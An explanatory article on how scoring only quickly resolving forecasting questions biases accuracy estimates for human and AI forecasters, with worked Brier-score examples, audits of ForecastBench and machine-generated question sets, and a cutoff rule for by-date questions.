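# Selection bias from scoring only the forecasting questions that resolve quickly

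## Which forecasts get scored and which do not

A probability forecast gives the chance of a future event, such as a 20% chance that a bill passes this year or a 70% chance that a company misses its sales target. Professional analysts, amateurs on public platforms and, more recently, language models all make such forecasts, and people who plan to act on them need to know how accurate the forecaster has been. Scoring a forecast requires knowing the answer, and the answers available today are mostly to questions that could be settled quickly and clearly. Many of the forecasts people want most are about distant or loosely defined outcomes and can't be scored yet. Selection bias arises when the cases that can be observed differ systematically from the cases of interest. In forecasting, it is the difference between a forecaster's accuracy on questions with known answers and their accuracy on all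 the questions people ask them.

### From question to score

The forecasting platform Metaculus publishes fairly detailed rules, so it serves as the example here. Any user can propose a question, and moderators choose the best proposals and edit them for clarity. Forecasting starts on a question's open date and stops on its closing date. The resolution date is when the platform expects to know the answer. An administrator then resolves the question, normally as Yes or No if it is a yes-or-no question, and the forecasters receive their scores.

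Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. Suppose somebody answered 20% on 1 January 2026. The *horizon* of that forecast is the time from the forecast to the date by which the question must be decided, which is four years and known from the start. The *time to resolution* is how long the question actually takes to resolve, so it depends on what happens. It is two and a half years if a crew lands on 1 July 2028, and four years if nobody lands before 2030.

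The Moon question is a *by-date question*. It can resolve Yes on any day before the deadline, but it usually can't resolve No until the deadline. A *fixed-date question*, such as which party wins the US presidential election of November 2028, resolves on a scheduled day whatever the answer. Carelessly mixing the two kinds leads to *early-resolution bias*, the distortion caused by scoring by-date questions as soon as the event happens while the other questions are still unresolved.

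The usual grade for a yes-or-no forecast is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0. Scores are averaged over questions, and lower is better. The 20% forecast on the Moon landing will score 0.64 if someone lands and 0.04 if nobody does. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, but both it and the Brier score are *proper scoring rules*, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Metaculus illustrates this with a die. Someone who thinks a fair die has a one-in-six chance of showing a six expects a Brier score of about 0.139 if they state that probability, and a worse score of 0.153 if they say 5%. Under a naive rule where the score is the probability the forecaster put on the right answer (higher being better), they would average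 0.72 by stating their true belief and 0.80 by saying 5%. A proper rule removes this incentive to exaggerate on each question, but it doesn't affect which questions are included in the average.

*Target questions are* the questions someone wants to rely on the forecaster to answer, whether or not anyone can score them yet. The *resolved set* is the questions whose answers are known at the time of evaluation and which therefore count toward the score. A satellite insurer might care about a launch next month, a Moon landing by 2030 and a permanent lunar base by 2040. All three are target questions, but only the launch will be in the resolved set by the end of the year.

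### Forecasts without a score

The most common reason for a missing score, and the one that matters here, is that the question has not resolved yet. ForecastBench, a running benchmark of AI forecasters, attaches eight standard resolution dates to each question it draws from a data series. When *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) evaluated a forecasting system on 200 of these questions, only the first three dates had passed, at 7, 30 and 90 days. Forecasts for the other five dates can be scored once those dates pass, but until then the scores on these questions cover only forecasts up to 90 days ahead.

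Other forecasts will never be scored because their questions cannot be settled. Metaculus resolves a question as ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question's wording or assumptions do not fit them. It scores neither. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an expert check 100 machine-written questions. Three needed annulling, one because a US government shutdown had halted its data source and two because the sources they named did not publish the required figures. They put their annulment rate at about 4%, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus. Questions that resolve further in the future are harder to write without loopholes, as Metaculus warns its users, so they are probably annulled more often.

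Some proposed questions are filtered out before anyone can forecast them. Metaculus turns down some good proposals so that each question it publishes gets enough attention. The pipeline that Bosse and colleagues built filters more heavily. It generated 14,073 candidate questions from 2,500 pieces of source text and kept 1,499. It removed duplicates and kept only candidates that automated checkers rated "great" for both quality and lack of ambiguity, and near-certain to be resolvable by machine. The instructions also required every question to resolve between 15 October and 31 December 2025, even though 500 of the source texts were rationales for forecasts of company revenue in 2030 and 2035.

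*Improving judgments of existential risk* describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance: rigorous answers to the questions that matter most for policy may take decades, by which time the policy is too late. Researchers who want a clean test this year therefore have to give up relevance. But questions go unscored for several reasons, which call for different responses, and a study's sample often mixes them. For example, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compares errors by people and by language models, uses 568 unambiguous Metaculus questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025 and had at least 20 forecasters. This leaves out some questions because they had not resolved yet, some because they were badly worded, and others because too few people forecast them. Of these, only the questions that had not resolved yet will get a score later.

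### The size of the error

For those questions one can write the problem down exactly. Take every question a forecaster has answered and suppose that each will eventually resolve. Let L be the score a forecast will eventually get, and let R be 1 if its question has resolved by now and 0 if it has not. P(R) is the share that has resolved. Then

mean L on resolved questions − mean L on all questions = Cov(R, L) / P(R)

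where the covariance, Cov(R, L), is the mean of R × L minus the mean of R times the mean of L. The proof takes two lines. The mean score on resolved questions is the mean of R × L divided by P(R), since R wipes out every unresolved question. Subtract the mean of L, put both terms over P(R), and the numerator is the covariance.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives the identity for samples of any kind and traces it to work by Hartley and Ross in 1954. He stresses that it is algebra and assumes nothing about how the sample arose. It does require correct recorded values, which in forecasting means correctly resolved questions. Resolution errors are a separate problem, and Bosse and colleagues estimate that their automated resolver is wrong about 5% of the time.

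Suppose 60 of 100 questions have resolved, with a mean Brier score of 0.10, and the other 40 will average 0.20. The true mean is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.14, so the published 0.10 is too low by 0.04, which makes the forecaster look better because lower Brier scores are better. The covariance between R, which is 1 for resolved questions and 0 for the rest, and L, the Brier score, gives the same bias. The mean of R × L is 0.06 and the product of the two means is 0.6 × 0.14 = 0.084, so the covariance is −0.024, and dividing by 0.6 gives −0.04. It is quicker to multiply the unresolved share by the difference between the groups' mean scores: 0.4 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.04.

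If whether a question has resolved is unrelated to L, the covariance is zero and so is the bias. This would be true, apart from sampling error, of a platform that chose 60 of its 100 questions at random and learned their answers immediately. Real platforms learn the answers to short-term, clear questions first, and whether that helps or hurts the score depends on how the forecaster does on the rest. If the long-term questions are harder, the published score makes the forecaster look better than they are. But the open questions may also include many unlikely events with deadlines in 2035, to which the forecaster has sensibly given a 3% chance, and most of those forecasts will eventually score 0.0009. With the numbers in the example swapped, so that the resolved questions average 0.20 and the open ones 0.10, the published score makes the forecaster look worse than they are by the same 0.04.

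There is some evidence that a sample can be easier than the wider set on one kind of question and harder on another. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* ran its system on all the ForecastBench questions it could, more than 23,000 resolved entries, to check how typical its main test sample was. It used an index derived from the Brier score, on which higher is better. The sampled questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms were 6.5 points easier than the wider set, and those from data series were 1.2 points harder. Both sets had already resolved, so the comparison doesn't show how forecasts on the open questions will score.

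A larger resolved set does not by itself reduce the error either. With 6,000 of 10,000 questions resolved and the same averages, the error is still 0.04, but the confidence interval around the wrong number is much narrower. Meng rewrites the identity as the product of the correlation between R and L, the square root of (1 − f)/f, where f is the resolved share, and the standard deviation of L. If individual Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, a correlation of about −0.24 produces an error of 0.04 when 60% of the questions have resolved. When only 5% have resolved, a correlation of about −0.05 is enough. For the 2016 US election, Meng estimates a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Trump and reporting it in a large survey, which was enough to make 2.3 million responses about as informative as a random sample of 400.

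The correlation cannot be estimated from the recorded cases alone, as *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) points out for surveys. In the example, nothing about the sixty scores averaging 0.10 shows that the later ones will average 0.20. Correcting for this requires outside information, such as the horizon and subject of the open questions, so that resolved questions resembling them can be given more weight. *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (Kim and Wang, 2018) sets out the conditions for such reweighting. One is *overlap*, which means that every kind of target question must also occur in the resolved set. The insurer's question about 2040 fails this condition if no forecast with a horizon of fourteen years has ever resolved.

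### What people ask a score to show

This matters for AI assistants that people test on past questions and then trust on open ones. The test is usually a *backtest*, in which the forecaster gets only what was known at an earlier date and predicts events that have happened since. For a language model, that date can't be before the end of its training data, because the model may have been trained on the answers. A model whose training data end in June 2026 and that is tested at the start of October can therefore be scored only on forecasts up to about three months ahead. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) observe in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that this window has been shrinking as developers release models sooner after their training data end. They warn that success at short range may not carry over to long range, but the support they cite is a paper on financial prediction,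 and for questions of general judgement this remains more a concern than an established result.

The user, meanwhile, asks whether a supplier will survive the next five years. Policymakers face the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that forecasts of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work lack a body of resolved predictions to check them against, and that decision-makers are relying on the forecasting methods anyway.

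Selection most affects claims about the *level* of accuracy. Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.107 for one of its aggregate forecasts on questions that resolved in 2021. That score is a fair measure of accuracy on those questions, but as an estimate of accuracy on an open question, it has the full error given by the identity. Levels also depend heavily on the mix of questions. As Paleka and colleagues point out, a forecaster who knows only how often such events happen, and forecasts that rate, can expect a score of 0.25 on coin-flip questions and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance, with no difference in skill.

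A *ranking* of forecasters is more reliable than their individual scores if they all answered the same questions, because any error they share cancels. The error in the gap between forecasters A and B is the covariance of R with the difference between their scores, divided by P(R). *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* relies on this cancellation when it assumes that the bias in its sample will affect other methods in the same way. That assumption can fail. Suppose A has the scores from the earlier example, 0.10 on the resolved questions and 0.20 on the open ones, while B has 0.12 and 0.15. A leads on the resolved questions, but B will win on the full hundred, by 0.132 to 0.140. Ranking forecasters who answered different questions requires a *difficulty adjustment*, which subtracts from each score an estimate of how hard the question was, so that 0.15 on close elections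 can beat 0.05 on near-certainties.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. About 70% of the things a calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely come true. Good calibration does not by itself make a forecast useful. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals in a conclave a 1% chance of becoming pope. This forecast is perfectly calibrated but useless. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others. The second forecast looks worse calibrated on this small sample, but it rightly gets the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better).

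Selection can also distort a forecaster's average Brier score without affecting their measured calibration. Suppose a forecaster says 95% on the easy questions that resolve first and 60% on the hard ones still open, and is right exactly that often in each group. They are perfectly calibrated in both groups, but their Brier score is 0.0475 on the first and 0.24 on the second. Selection distorts calibration when, among forecasts with the same stated probability, the answer affects how soon the question resolves. By-date questions have this property because they can resolve Yes before the deadline.

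## Describing how the scored questions differ from the questions that matter

The first step in any correction for selection is to describe both the target questions, meaning the ones that matter, and the questions that have resolved. The person who will rely on the forecasts lists the target questions, describes them by a few properties that could affect accuracy, and then describes the resolved questions by the same properties. The target list should come first because someone who starts from a benchmark can easily think only of the kinds of question it covers.

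### The audit table

Suppose that in October 2026 a housing ministry is considering a law to speed up planning permission, and an adviser there wants to ask an AI forecaster what will have changed by October 2031 if parliament passes it. She writes down four questions: whether builders will complete more homes a year than they do now, whether rents will take a smaller share of the typical income, whether a later government will have repealed the law, and whether young families will find housing affordable. She can then fill the first row of the table.

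| Set | Horizon | Sharpness of criteria | Subject | Base rate | Past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target questions | Five years | Three fairly sharp, one vague | National housing policy | About 36% (4 of 11 similar reforms abroad met their aims) | Yearly figures on building and rents, but few comparable reforms |
| Resolved set | | | | | |
| Difference | | | | | |

The first column records the horizon, not the time to resolution. An average horizon can be misleading, because nine one-month questions and one ten-year question average about thirteen months, which is far from the horizon of any of them. It is better to report the share of questions in a few bands, such as under three months, three months to a year, and longer.

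Bosse and colleagues instruct one of their automated checkers to test a question's sharpness by considering whether ten people who looked at the question and the source that settles it would broadly agree on the answer. The adviser's question about completed homes passes this test, but her question about young families doesn't, because people disagree about what counts as affordable and which families count as young.

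The base rate is the share of questions that resolve Yes. Always forecasting it gives a Brier score of about 0.106 on a set where 12% of questions resolve Yes, and about 0.23 on the adviser's questions, where 36% do. A published score of 0.10 would therefore be unremarkable on the first set but impressive on the second. The adviser can only estimate the base rate of her own questions, so it helps to record where the estimate came from.

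The last column matters because extrapolating from decades of figures is a different task from forecasting something with no precedent. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that many of the most important questions have no well-defined data series, and gives the example of whether anyone will use a nuclear weapon offensively in the next ten years.

The adviser may want one more column, because all of her questions assume that the law passes. If parliament rejects it, none of them will resolve as she meant. Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around such conditional questions. They argue that knowing an event has a 20% chance does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given action would change that chance. Bosse and colleagues list conditional questions mainly as future work. A forecaster with a long record on unconditional questions can have almost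 no record of predicting what would happen under a particular policy.

### What real question sets contain

ForecastBench draws on nine sources for its questions. Four are platforms where people already forecast or bet: the prediction markets Polymarket and Manifold, Metaculus, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The benchmark calls their questions market questions. The other five supply data that software uses to write questions from templates, such as whether a share price, the temperature at a French weather station or a country's count of protests will be higher on a later date than now. By late 2025 the benchmark was releasing 500 questions every two weeks, half of each kind.

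Each data-series question has eight resolution dates, at 7, 30, 90 and 180 days and at one, three, five and ten years. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* took its main sample from the rounds of 26 October and 9 November 2025 and used answers known by 10 April 2026. The 180-day date for the October round was 24 April, two weeks too late to be included. The benchmark also has the five-year forecasts the adviser needs, but it began in 2024, so the first answers to them won't arrive until 2029. Of the roughly 250 market questions in each round, only about 100 had resolved by the April cutoff.

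The next table uses the audit's columns to compare both halves of that sample with a spring 2025 Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters and the machine-written questions of Bosse and colleagues.

| Resolved set | Horizon | Sharpness of criteria | Subject | Resolved Yes | Past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench market questions (200) | One week to five months | Written rules on each platform | Mixed, with 126 from Polymarket | 12% | A market price or crowd forecast for each |
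| ForecastBench data-series questions (200) | 7, 30 and 90 days | A published figure or web page | Share prices, economic indicators, temperatures, conflict, Wikipedia facts | 35% | Often years of records |
| Metaculus AI tournament (113) | Mostly one to eight weeks | Written rules | Domestic politics 31%, geopolitics and conflict 26% | 22% | No crowd forecast |
| Bosse and colleagues (1,499) | About ten weeks or less | Top rating from automated checkers | Regulation 22.5%, US government 12.6% | 29% | Latest figures supplied with each question |

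The longest horizon in any row is five months, so the overlap condition fails for the adviser's five-year questions whichever set she picks. She can use the other columns to judge what else would change even if the condition held.

Selecting questions by how soon they resolve can also change the mix of subjects. Karger and colleagues describe drawing an equal number of questions from each source, but of the 200 resolved market questions, 126 came from Polymarket and only 20 from Metaculus. Unless the benchmark had changed its sampling by then, Polymarket's questions must have resolved much sooner. According to Paleka and colleagues, Polymarket leans heavily towards cryptocurrency prices and sport, and prediction markets in general over-represent American politics, economics and sport. They argue that requiring questions to resolve within a test window makes such skews worse, and the Polymarket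 count is consistent with that.

Base rates also change with the horizon, even when the wording doesn't. Half of the 40 Wikipedia questions in the sample were about whether a vaccine for some disease would exist by a given date. No such vaccine appeared within the horizons of one to three months, and a forecaster could get nearly all of these questions right by knowing that vaccines take years to develop. The benchmark includes the same question with a ten-year date, where a confident No is much riskier. The adviser should therefore estimate base rates at her own horizon instead of copying them from a shorter one.

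The market prices in the top row can account for most of a system's score. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* uses an index equal to 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the mean Brier score, so that always saying 50% earns 50 and a perfect forecaster earns 100. On market questions, its system scored 83.8 with the market price in its instructions. Copying the price scored 81.5, and the difference between the two is within the range of chance. There is no market on the adviser's housing law, so a system forecasting it would lack most of what produced the 83.8.

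The choice of questions changed the system's score by about 2.7 points. It scored about 72 on the two-round sample and about 69 on the wider set of resolved questions mentioned in the first section, which came from 14 rounds. The sample was 6.5 points easier on market questions and 1.2 points harder on data-series questions, and the benchmark gives the two kinds equal weight. On identical questions, the system led Cassi, the one rival that had entered both rounds, by 2.4 points. A reader who compared one system's score on the sample with another's on the wider set could therefore mistake the difference in questions for a respectable lead.

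Neither set can be used to measure accuracy at the adviser's horizon. The benchmark's next standard date after one year is three years, and no three-year date had arrived, so neither set contains a data-series forecast more than a year ahead.

The study also found that, across 400 questions and twelve configurations from its own experiments, the question accounted for 62% of the variation in scores and the configuration for under 3%. Twelve unrelated forecasters would probably have differed more than these configurations, which all came from one project. Still, the system's average score differed greatly between question sources. It was 83.0 on Wikipedia questions and 49.6, no better than chance, on share prices.

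### How a question generator filters

The question sets above partly reflect what people chose to ask. Those choices are easier to see when a machine writes the questions, because somebody had to put them into its instructions. Bosse and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company FutureSearch, rank the qualities they wanted. The primary ones include timely resolution, unambiguous criteria and base rates away from 0% and 100%. Decision relevance and varied time horizons are secondary. This ranking is reasonable for their purpose, which was to find out within a few months whether better AI models forecast better. Another primary aim is for the set to represent real-world forecasting tasks, at least in the skills required. Nobody has used this set to test whether forecasting over five years takes the same skills as forecasting over ten weeks.

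In their pipeline, an AI agent reads each news article or company revenue forecast, searches the web and proposes several rough questions. Much of the selection happens at this step, before any filter runs, because the agent's instructions exclude many questions. They rule out questions whose conclusive data will appear only after the end of 2025, questions to which a good forecaster would assign a probability below 5% or above 95%, and questions where a forecaster can do little better than look up an option price. Excluding extreme probabilities helps distinguish good forecasters from bad ones, but it also excludes nuclear war, new pandemics and most other rare disasters.

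A second agent then rewrites every rough question with exact definitions, dates and a source. It may move a numerical threshold to the point where the outcome is most uncertain, and it is told to put the quality of the question ahead of faithfulness to the original. All 14,073 candidates came through this step, though some may have become different questions. For example, the housing ministry might have to find emergency money if fewer than 150,000 homes were built in a year. If the likely figure is around 210,000, the agent would be inclined to ask about 210,000 instead of the threshold that matters to the ministry.

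A quality checker then rejects questions on which more research would not improve the forecast, and those about events that may happen but whose figures may come out too late. An ambiguity checker looks for undefined terms, missing time zones and sources that people could read in different ways. It flags, for example, any question that depends on whether a newspaper "endorsed" somebody. To pass, a question needs a rating above "good" from both checkers.

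A resolvability checker opens the named source to check that it exists, is free to read and shows the figure in question. It keeps a question only if it estimates that an AI agent would have a better than 95% chance of settling it later. This removes poorly documented subjects, including many bureaucratic matters where the only evidence that something did not happen is that nobody reported it. A fourth check produces a quick forecast. Bosse and colleagues had planned to drop questions with forecasts below 2% or above 98%, but found so few that they kept them. Finally, software groups similar questions and a language model removes duplicates within each group.

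About one candidate question in nine survived. The totals before and after don't show which filter removed the most questions, so anyone who builds such a pipeline should record the count after each step. Those counts would show whether the filters removed thousands of duplicates, which is harmless, or thousands of questions whose answers would take too long to publish, which is the selection the audit is meant to detect.

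The short window affected the answers. Many questions were about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within about three months. Bosse and colleagues observe that these almost always resolved No, because governments and bodies like the EU move slowly. Given five years, many of the same institutions would presumably carry out their plans. A forecaster tuned to this set could therefore learn that announced plans don't happen, a rule that works for the autumn of 2025 but might mislead the adviser.

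Some generators write questions after the event, which adds another bias because, as Paleka and colleagues point out, the news mostly covers things that happened. It also covers companies less once they have closed. Someone in 2024 could sensibly have asked what a struggling company's revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025, but if the company shut down in the first quarter of that year, a generator using later news would be unlikely to produce that question. Other questions are so specific that only someone who knew the outcome would ask them. One dataset included a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of that dataset was similarly over-specific, though they call this judgement subjective. An audit should therefore note whether the questions were written before or after the answers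 were known.

### Filters that remove the fastest questions

Some filters instead tend to exclude questions that resolve quickly. Karger and colleagues take market questions with a lot of trading, because these tend to be of higher quality, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* required at least 20 forecasters per question. Questions take time to attract that many people. A question that gains two forecasters a day needs ten days to reach 20, so one that resolves in a week would be excluded.

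Requiring a minimum number of forecasters should matter most on Manifold. Paleka and colleagues mention the platform's many personal questions, such as whether the question's author will go to the gym today. Such a question resolves by midnight, usually before many strangers have noticed it. The requirement therefore probably removes mainly fast-resolving questions and lengthens the average horizon of those that remain. It would also remove slow questions that nobody finds interesting, so measuring the size of the effect requires comparing horizons before and after filtering. The direction of the effect may differ on other platforms, since a question about tonight's big match can attract many forecasters within an hour.

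Schedules can have the same effect. Karger and colleagues fix each set of questions ten days before forecasts are due, to leave time for a survey of human forecasters, so they can't use market questions that resolve in those ten days. Bosse and colleagues wrote their questions around the end of September and allowed none to resolve before 15 October. In ForecastBench, the trading requirement and the ten-day gap remove the fastest market questions, and the study's April cutoff removes the slow ones. This may partly explain why most of the market questions in the sample had horizons of one to five months. An auditor who recorded only "short horizons" would miss that the set also has few questions about the next week, which is a problem for anyone who needs forecasts for that period.

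### What sharp criteria cost

The adviser could make her vague question scoreable by asking whether the median rent will be below 30% of the median income of households under 35, instead of whether young families will find housing affordable. Bosse and colleagues recommend this kind of replacement to their rewriting agent. For example, they suggest replacing a question about war between China and Taiwan with one about whether either side will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours, since "missile" is much easier to define than "war".

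Even a perfect forecast of the stand-in leaves some of the original question unanswered. Suppose a forecaster gives the missile question 10%, and this is the right probability. The user believes that if the missiles fly there is an 80% chance of a war, and that if they don't there is still a 5% chance, perhaps through a blockade that escalates at sea. The probability of war is then

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.125

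More than a third of this, 0.045, comes from the user's own 5%. Resolved missile questions can't test that figure, however many there are. And the missile forecaster may be good because they understand missile deployments, which helps little in forecasting a blockade.

Sometimes a scored question is obviously different from the question it stands in for. One of the generated questions was whether the main decisions of the 2025 UN climate conference would contain the exact phrase "phase-out of fossil fuels". Anyone can check this by searching the text, but predicting it well takes a feel for how diplomats negotiate texts, which is not what a user needs if they care about how much coal and oil the world burns.

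In other cases, two stand-ins that sound similar produce very different forecasts. Sarma and colleagues describe a survey that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task and, separately, when labour would be fully automated. The median answer was 2047 for the first question and 2116 for the second. Full automation also requires the economy to adopt the machines, which explains some of the gap, but Sarma and colleagues also report that the framing of a question can move the estimate by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. Someone who asks when AI will "take over most work" could get either answer, depending on which stand-in the question-writer picked.

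*Improving judgments of existential risk*, by Philip Tetlock and co-authors, describes this problem as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. A relevant question can be hard to score because its answer is far in the future or because its wording is vague. ForecastBench has questions about whether a given day in October 2035 will be warmer in the French town of Mont-de-Marsan than a given day in October 2025. These questions are precise, although their answers are a decade away. Whether young families can afford housing today is a question about the present, but it is vague enough that people would still argue about the answer.

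Waiting solves the first problem. The adviser's question about completed homes is both rigorous and relevant, and somebody will be able to score it in 2031. Waiting doesn't help with the question about young families, so she has to choose a stand-in or do without a score. She could use several stand-ins, such as the rent threshold and the average age of first-time buyers, and write down what each combination of answers would mean for the law before seeing any forecasts. If she can't say whether she would still call the reform a success if rents fell but buyers kept getting older, better forecasts of either number won't resolve that uncertainty.

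## Choosing a cutoff that does not favour events that happened early

Computing an accuracy figure requires a cutoff, the date after which new answers no longer count. For fixed-date questions, including every question that has resolved by the cutoff only leaves out the later ones, but for by-date questions it counts early Yeses and omits Nos whose deadlines have not passed. This early-resolution bias can be large enough to rank a reckless forecaster above an honest and well-informed one.

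### One hundred ten-year questions

Suppose a platform opens 100 questions on the same day, each about whether some event will happen within ten years. Each event has a true probability of 30%, and the ones that happen are spread evenly over the decade, about three a year. An honest forecaster gives 30% on every question, which is the best anyone can do with the information available, while a reckless one gives 90% on every question.

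After two years, six questions have resolved, all Yes, because their events have happened. The honest forecaster's Brier score on each is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49, almost twice the 0.25 they would get by saying 50%. The reckless forecaster's is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. But 94 questions are still open, and 70 of them will resolve No. Over all 100 questions, the honest forecaster will score 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 and the reckless one 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57.

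| Time since opening | Resolved Yes | Resolved No | Honest forecaster (30%) | Reckless forecaster (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 6 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Five years | 15 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Nine years | 27 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| After the deadline | 30 | 70 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

Waiting a little longer doesn't help, because the scores stay wrong until the deadline, when all 70 No questions resolve at once. Comparing the two forecasters doesn't cancel the error either, because the error makes one look worse by 0.28 and the other look better by 0.56.

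Real platforms keep opening new questions, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose this platform opens 100 such questions at the start of every year, and an evaluator scores everything that has resolved by the end of year twelve. The three oldest batches have reached their deadlines, with 90 Yeses and 210 Nos. The nine younger batches have not, so their only resolved questions are 135 Yeses. This makes 225 of the 435 resolved questions Yes, or 52%, although the true rate is 30%. The honest forecaster now scores 0.30 and beats the reckless one, who scores 0.40, but still loses to someone who says 50% every time and scores 0.25.

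The bias can also disappear by luck. Once the platform is more than ten years old, the questions that resolve in any one year include about three Yeses from each of ten batches and 70 Nos from the batch that reaches its deadline, so 30% are Yes, which is the true rate. This happens only if the platform opens the same number of questions every year. If it had started opening twice as many five years ago, the year's answers would include 45 Yeses and still only 70 Nos, so 39% would be Yes. A growing platform's annual accuracy report can therefore be biased even if the platform is older than its longest questions.

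### The forecaster's dilemma

The Brier score is proper, so an honest forecast should have the best expected score. That guarantee assumes that both outcomes count equally. Suppose instead that a question enters the score by the cutoff with probability a if its eventual answer is Yes, and with probability b if it is No. A forecaster who believes p and states q can then expect to contribute

p × a × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × b × q²

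to the total. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives the forecast with the best expected score:

q = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If a and b are equal, q equals p, and forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe. Two years into the ten-year example, a is 0.2 and b is zero, so the best forecast is 100% whatever the forecaster believes. On the twelve-year-old platform, a is 0.625 and b is 0.25, and the best forecast for an event with a 30% chance is 52%.

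This is the yes-or-no case of a result that Gneiting and Ranjan published in 2011. If an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the best forecast becomes the true distribution multiplied by that weight and rescaled. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) applies this to the public habit of checking forecasts only after a disaster. In 2012, for example, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake, though the scientists later won their appeal. If people examine earthquake forecasts only after earthquakes, a forecaster does best by always predicting one.

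Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the effect by simulating 10,000 random numbers. Each number is the sum of a part that a skilled forecaster knows in advance and unpredictable noise that has twice the variance of the known part. The perfect forecaster states the known part. An "extremist" knows just as much but adds 2.5 to every forecast, even though the numbers have a standard deviation of only 1. Over all the cases, the perfect forecaster's mean squared error is 0.67 and the extremist's is 6.96. On the largest 5% of the numbers, however, the extremist's error is 1.61 and the perfect forecaster's is 2.12. The ranking also reverses when the forecasters state full probability distributions instead of single numbers.

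The reversal depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When the known part is large compared with the noise, the perfect forecaster scores better even on the extreme cases. Similarly, a forecaster who could tell which 30 of the ten-year events would happen, and gave each 95%, would score 0.0025 on the first six and beat the reckless forecaster. Few people know that much about the next ten years, so early scoring is most dangerous on the long, uncertain questions where people most want a quick answer.

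*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives an everyday example. A supermarket forecasts the daily sales of thousands of items, and a manager looks up the ones that sold nothing. Every forecast for those items was too high, because nobody predicts negative sales, and this would be true even if the forecaster were perfectly calibrated. Tichy recommends grouping items by forecast instead of by outcome. The manager would then take all the items forecast to sell about five and check whether they sold five on average.

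People also normally check calibration by grouping questions by forecast, but this doesn't remove early-resolution bias. After two years, the honest forecaster's 30% group contains six resolved questions, all of which resolved Yes, so on the calibration chart, events they call 30% likely appear to happen every time. The supermarket manager can avoid this problem because the day's sales of every item are already known. An evaluator of by-date questions has to make sure that every question's outcome is known before grouping them.

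### The cutoff rule and its cost

Evaluators can correct this bias by keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been verified by the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues recommend this for backtests, and *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) applies it to Metaculus data. A by-date question qualifies if its deadline, plus any time needed to publish and check the answer, falls before the cutoff. The evaluator knows the deadline when the question opens, so the outcome doesn't affect whether the question is included.

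Suppose the cutoff is October 2026 and two questions are about events that happened in 2023. The question with a deadline of December 2025 counts toward the score, but the one with a deadline of December 2035 is left out until then, even though everybody already knows the answer. On the twelve-year-old platform, the rule keeps the 300 questions in the three oldest batches and sets aside 135 others, all of which resolved Yes. The honest forecaster's score returns to 0.21.

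Questions that resolved Yes early belong in the score once their deadlines have passed. If the evaluator waited the full ten years and then dropped the six questions whose events happened in the first two years, 24 of the remaining 94 questions would be Yes, or about 26%. That set would favour forecasters whose probabilities are too low.

The rule excludes few short questions. Hoga and Lehmann excluded 35 events and kept about 2,000, because the median forecast in their main sample looked only 118 days ahead and most deadlines had passed. When questions are long, the rule can exclude all of them. Two years into the ten-year example, no question qualifies, and none will for another eight years. The evaluator then has no score for those questions, which is better than a score that ranks the reckless forecaster first. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that the rule reduces the already small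 supply of questions for testing language models.

Weights based on features known in advance can't fill this gap, because no amount of extra weight on six Yeses will produce a No.

An evaluator can get some evidence sooner by asking for forecasts for several dates from the start. The honest forecaster would give each event a 6% chance of happening within two years and a 30% chance within ten. After two years, the evaluator knows the answer to the two-year question in all 100 cases: six are Yes and 94 are No. The honest forecaster scores about 0.056. If the reckless forecaster spreads their 90% evenly over the decade, they give 18% for the first two years and score about 0.071. The ranking is now correct, but the gap is small and doesn't directly measure accuracy over the other eight years.

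Lerch and colleagues discuss similar scores for extreme outcomes. For floods, such a score would compare the forecast probability of passing each high-water mark with what happened, in dry years as well as wet ones. Evaluators can emphasise the part of the forecast that matters most, as long as they score every case. Asking about intermediate dates applies the same principle to time. Other methods, such as chained forecasts, give feedback before any answer is known but don't replace this check against real outcomes.

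### Questions that can be ruled out early

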